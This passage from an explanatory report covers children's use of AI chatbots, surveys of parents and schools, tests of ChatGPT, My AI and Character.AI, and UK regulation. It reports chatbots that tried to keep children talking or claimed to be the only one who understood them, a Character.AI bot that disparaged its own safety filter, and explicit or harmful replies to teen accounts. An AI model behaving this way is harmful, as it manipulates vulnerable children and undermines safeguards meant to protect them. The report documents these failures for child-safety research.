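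The Australian results also show that counting users of companion chatbots is a poor way to measure companionship. Half of the children who had used an assistant had used it for something personal or social, such as getting health advice or talking about their feelings. Among children who had used a companion chatbot, 45% (77 children) had used it this way, although some may have been unwilling to say. Of the children who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, 9% had done so from the start and 35% only after using it many times.

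### Vulnerable children in other research

eSafety compared children with and without a disability, a category that includes neurodivergence, mental health conditions and chronic illness, and so resembles the British definition of vulnerable children. Of those with a disability, 12% had used a companion chatbot, compared with 7% of the others. The gap is smaller than the one for Character.AI in the UK, but it runs the same way.

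Australian children with a disability were no more likely than others to have used an assistant (76% against 79%, not a statistically significant difference). This differs from the British results and makes the Australian evidence somewhat more persuasive, because these children's greater use of companion chatbots does not simply reflect greater use of chatbots in general. They may still have tried more products each.

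The Australian researchers also separated some of the conditions that Internet Matters combines. In their survey, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition and 12% of neurodivergent children had used a companion chatbot. Among children with a mental health condition who had used any chatbot, 39% had asked about their mental health or wellbeing, compared with 18% of users without a disability. This suggests that the British average for vulnerable children may hide large differences, though the Australian survey included only 150 children with a mental health condition. Companion chatbot use was even higher among teenagers who identified as gay, bisexual or otherwise sexually diverse, at 27%, compared with 8% of heterosexual teenagers. The 27% figure comes from only 96 teenagers, and the British definition of vulnerability does not include sexuality.

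*AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents in a survey in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Here too, the share was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. They mostly used chatbots alongside other kinds of help, which is some reassurance for those who fear that children will stop turning to people.

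In eSafety's Australian survey, 63% of users who had ever been made to feel bad by a chatbot had told a real person about it at least sometimes, and 46% had told the chatbot. Among all users, 8% had met a chatbot that tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop, and 5% had met one that claimed to be the only one who understood them. Such experiences were about as common among children with a disability as among other children.

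Loneliness itself has received less attention. In a 2026 study of Americans aged 9 to 17, cited by eSafety, O'Neil and colleagues found that children who used AI were especially likely to talk to it about their emotions or private difficulties if they were lonely or had trouble making friends. This connects loneliness with chatbot use more directly than the British survey does, since a child with a care plan can have plenty of friends. But it does not establish whether the loneliness came before the chatbot use.

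## What did parents, schools and chatbot makers do to protect children?

Most parents in the spring 2025 survey were uneasy about children's use of AI, and 57% had talked to their children about it at least once. Internet Matters asked 2,000 parents how far they agreed with a series of statements. The largest share (64%) agreed that children will rely on AI to do their schoolwork. 62% worried about the accuracy of AI-generated information, 62% thought children might spend too much time using chatbots, and 60% thought children might believe that a chatbot is a real person. About half (51%) worried that chatbots would expose children to dangerous ideas, such as self-harm or drug-taking, and 49% worried about sexual or age-inappropriate conversations.

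Most of these statements were about children in general, but Internet Matters wrote in its press release as if parents had been describing their own, saying that six in ten worry "their children believe AI chatbots are real people". A parent can think that some children might make this mistake and still be sure that their own 16-year-old would not.

### What parents had talked about

Roughly one in five of the 2,000 parents surveyed had spoken to their child about how to judge whether AI content is truthful. The press release and one page of the report give the figure as 34% of parents, but the chart shows that this is 34% of the 1,146 who had talked about AI at all, or about 390 parents. The report's summary correctly limits the figure to that group.

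| Topic discussed | Of the 1,146 who had talked about AI | Of all 2,000 parents |
|---|---|---|
| AI not being a "real person" | 51% | 29% |
| What AI can do | 48% | 28% |
| What AI is | 38% | 22% |
| How people might use AI in future | 38% | 22% |
| Rules for using it | 37% | 21% |
| How to judge whether content is truthful | 34% | 19% |
| Risks to the child | 31% | 18% |
| Risks to society | 30% | 17% |

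The gap between the share of parents who worried about accuracy (62%) and the share who talked to their children about it is therefore wider than the press release suggests. But some of these parents had only young children, and a parent of a four-year-old may have good reason to wait. The report doesn't give separate figures for parents of teenagers, which would be a fairer test.

Age also helps to explain why 78% of children said their parents had spoken to them about AI, when only 57% of parents said they had. The children were aged 9 to 17, but the parents had children aged 3 to 17. The two figures would be consistent if, for example, 60% of the parents had a child of 9 or over, and 78% of those parents and about 26% of the others had talked about AI. It is plausible that 26% of parents with only younger children had done so. Parents and children may also disagree about what counts as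 a conversation. One 14-year-old boy said his father knew he used ChatGPT, but he didn't think they had discussed it in detail.

In some families, the children knew more about chatbots than their parents did. A 16-year-old boy had recently explained to his parents what chatbots could do, because they "had no clue". A 16-year-old girl said her father sometimes used AI when she asked him for help with homework.

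In Internet Matters' survey, 37% of the parents who had talked about AI had discussed rules, although the organisation concluded that parents were not setting specific rules. One father let his 14-year-old son use chatbots for schoolwork on the condition that the boy understood the work.

### What schools told children

Of the children surveyed, 57% had spoken with teachers or their school about AI, but repeated conversations were unusual. According to the report's summary, 18% of those who had spoken to a teacher recalled several conversations, which would be about 10% of all children. The chapter on schools seems to give the 18% as a share of all children, and no chart shows which is correct.

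In households earning more than £50,000 a year, 64% of children had had such a conversation, compared with 48% in households earning £10,000 to £50,000. The report does not give the size of the two groups. If each had 300 children, the margin of error for the gap would be about 8 points, so a 16-point difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Internet Matters links this gap to its earlier finding that media literacy teaching is a "postcode lottery", although the survey compared incomes, not places. It also cites research showing that private schools have more AI software and training. The gap may also arise because children in richer households use AI more, as they did in 2023, and so are more likely to bring it up with a teacher or remember being told about it.

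Teenagers in the focus groups described AI rules that varied between classrooms. A 16-year-old boy said his English teacher disliked AI because pupils would use it for essays, while his computing and science teachers encouraged it. A 15-year-old girl said some teachers accepted it if pupils didn't copy, and others didn't want them to use it at all. One school had made pupils sign a form promising not to pass off AI work as their own in coursework. Other schools had held a single assembly or never mentioned the subject.

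Some of this variation is reasonable, because an English teacher needs to see a pupil's own writing. But a pupil who has to guess which rule applies can guess wrong and get into trouble.

None of the teenagers said their school had discussed bias in language models or the environmental impact of AI. They generally wanted lessons on how to use chatbots and on the risks. A 17-year-old girl suggested starting these lessons around Year 9, when pupils are 13 or 14, although many children have already used a chatbot by then.

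### How the chatbots performed in tests

Internet Matters' researchers, posing as a 12-year-old boy and a 15-year-old girl, found that ChatGPT, My AI and Character.AI all relied on the age a user gave at sign-up. Some asked for a date of birth or an email address, but none checked that the age was true.

The chatbots' answers to sensitive questions varied, even from the same chatbot. When the researchers asked ChatGPT where to turn for help with restrictive eating, it linked to Childline, the UK's helpline for children. My AI gave the 15-year-old's account an explicit reply to a question about sex, but on another occasion it at first declined to answer the same question. When asked about weight loss, My AI withheld specific advice and recommended "reputable" online resources without naming any.

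A Character.AI chatbot began to give advice on rapid weight loss before the company's filter cut it off. When the researchers asked why, the chatbot replied that the filtering was frustrating and that some of the deleted material was not really dangerous. A child could have read that reply as permission to ignore the filter. Character.AI also recommended a character with a misogynistic and sexual description to the 15-year-old's account, although the company said it removed characters on mature topics for teenagers.

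The chatbots gave parents little control. ChatGPT had no parental controls. Snapchat let parents block My AI, but not read the conversations or filter topics. Character.AI could email parents a summary of how long their child had spent on it and which characters they had talked to, but parents could not set limits.

Two accounts can't show how common these failures were. But My AI's answers changed between two attempts, which is enough to show that one child might get a refusal and another an explicit reply.

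### What Internet Matters recommended

Internet Matters mainly asked companies for "safety by design", which means assessing the risks to children before releasing a product and pausing development where necessary. Chatbots would show different content to a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old, direct children to trusted sources of help, and explain where their information came from. Parents would get content filters, time limits and notifications when a child asked about something worrying.

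Internet Matters asked the government for age checks and clear guidance on the Online Safety Act. It also asked for AI literacy lessons at every stage of school, training for teachers, guidance on AI in schoolwork and a list of tools that are safe for classrooms. It suggested that parents try chatbots with their children.

Before the report came out in July 2025, the Department for Education had mostly published guidance on how teachers could use AI in their own work. A government review of England's curriculum was due to finish in late 2025, and Internet Matters saw it as a chance to add AI literacy. In May 2026, Internet Matters was still asking for stronger media and digital literacy support, in and out of school.

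### Parental alerts in ChatGPT

Products have changed more visibly. Fox News reported that OpenAI had announced tougher safety rules for teenage users while lawmakers, educators and campaigners were pressing AI companies to prove they could protect young people. Parents can now link their ChatGPT account to their child's and receive a warning if the child may be at risk of self-harm. Brinsa writes in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that trained reviewers decide whether to contact the parent, who gets the warning but not the conversation. This leaves teenagers some privacy to ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask at home. The warnings are similar to the notifications Internet Matters had recommended, though that does not show that its report influenced OpenAI.

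ChatGPT's alerts to parents do not always arrive. In October 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, tested four ChatGPT accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada, each linked to a parent's account. Researchers used each account to ask the same 30 questions about eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The British and Irish parent accounts received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parent accounts still had no warning at least five days after the tests ended. The eating disorder questions triggered no warnings, even though the researchers considered half of ChatGPT's first replies to those questions harmful.

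The group judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful, and the total rose to 98 (82%) after it pressed further on the rest. These percentages don't apply to ordinary use, because the group chose hard questions and judged the answers itself. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that the group had applied its method inconsistently across AI products. The missing alerts are harder to dismiss, because all four accounts began with identical questions.

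Testers at Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit, did receive an alert about disordered eating a month earlier, on a paid account. They reported that alerts came only on older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations, whereas the warnings in Britain and Ireland came quickly. OpenAI may have changed the system between the tests, or the alerts may be inconsistent. Either way, parents can't take the lack of an alert as evidence that their child is fine.

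### Character.AI's bankruptcy

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in the United States, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company cited "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) that several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in Futurism that the company settled a group of these cases earlier in the year. Lawsuits over children's safety were only part of the company's trouble, because it had also never earned enough to cover the cost of running its chatbots.

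On 2 December, Character.ai announced the outcome of its auction in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models, and plans to keep the service running. Disney bid $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of the technology. The court still has to approve both sales after a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

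Harrison Dupré reported that at least 2.1 million of Character.AI's estimated 21 million users are minors. Attorneys general from 42 US states opposed the sale of users' data. The company has since said that no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will pass to Smirks and Pangs. If so, children would lose their existing accounts in the move, but it is not yet clear what the new owner will allow under-18s to do.

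### Which chatbots the Online Safety Act covers

Internet Matters wanted the government to clarify how the Act applies to chatbots, and the regulator partly did so in Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). The Act covers a chatbot that is, or is part of, a service where users share content with each other, a service that searches more than one website or database, or a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio. It does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its user, does not search multiple sources and cannot generate pornography.

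By this test, the Act covers My AI, which is part of Snapchat. It probably also covers Character.AI, where users can make chatbots for others to use, and at least ChatGPT's web search. A companion app that only holds private conversations could fall outside the Act, even if a child came to depend on it. The rules are based on what a product can do, so they don't cover some of the emotional risks that most concerned Internet Matters.

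In April 2026, Parliament gave ministers new powers through the Crime and Policing Act and the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, expected ministers to use them to amend the Online Safety Act through secondary legislation, which does not require a new Act. The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content, according to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*. When that Act became law on 29 April, MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) described chatbots as "set to be brought into scope" of the illegal content rules, which implies that further steps were needed. Those rules would also leave out much of what worried Internet Matters, because bad advice and simulated affection are usually legal.

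Lawyers differ on whether the Act also made it a crime to supply a chatbot that produces certain prohibited content. Clyde & Co says it did. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, written after the Act passed, describes narrower offences aimed at AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The narrower account seems more likely, given the government's position. The House of Lords had voted for the broader offence in March, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* predicted that the government would oppose it in the Commons, preferring to extend the Online Safety Act.

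*The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing from October 2026, still described the Act as applying to user-to-user and search services. Ofcom has begun its own research on chatbots. According to its *Transparency notice* (2026), Ofcom also planned regular tests of social media and video services using fictional accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds, much as Internet Matters had done with chatbots.

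### Age checks and the planned social media ban

Age checks have become more common online since the Act's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. In Ofcom research reported by PocketGamer.biz in *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*, 51% of children aged 8 to 17 who used popular online services said they had been asked to prove their age, up from 41% before the duties began. Only 5% said they had got round a check, though 16% believed they could. These figures cover online services in general, so they don't show whether chatbot makers now check ages properly.

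The government plans to go much further with social media. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) sets out a ban for under-16s, backed by stronger age checks, to begin in spring 2027. It is to follow Australia's model, which covered Snapchat. If the British ban also covers Snapchat, under-16s will lose access to its chatbot, My AI, but the ban would not in itself keep them off ChatGPT or Gemini.

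Internet Matters had argued against a blanket ban of this kind. In its response to the government's consultation, it asked instead for restrictions on the riskiest features, and for age checks that would both keep children out of unsuitable services and give them safer versions of others.
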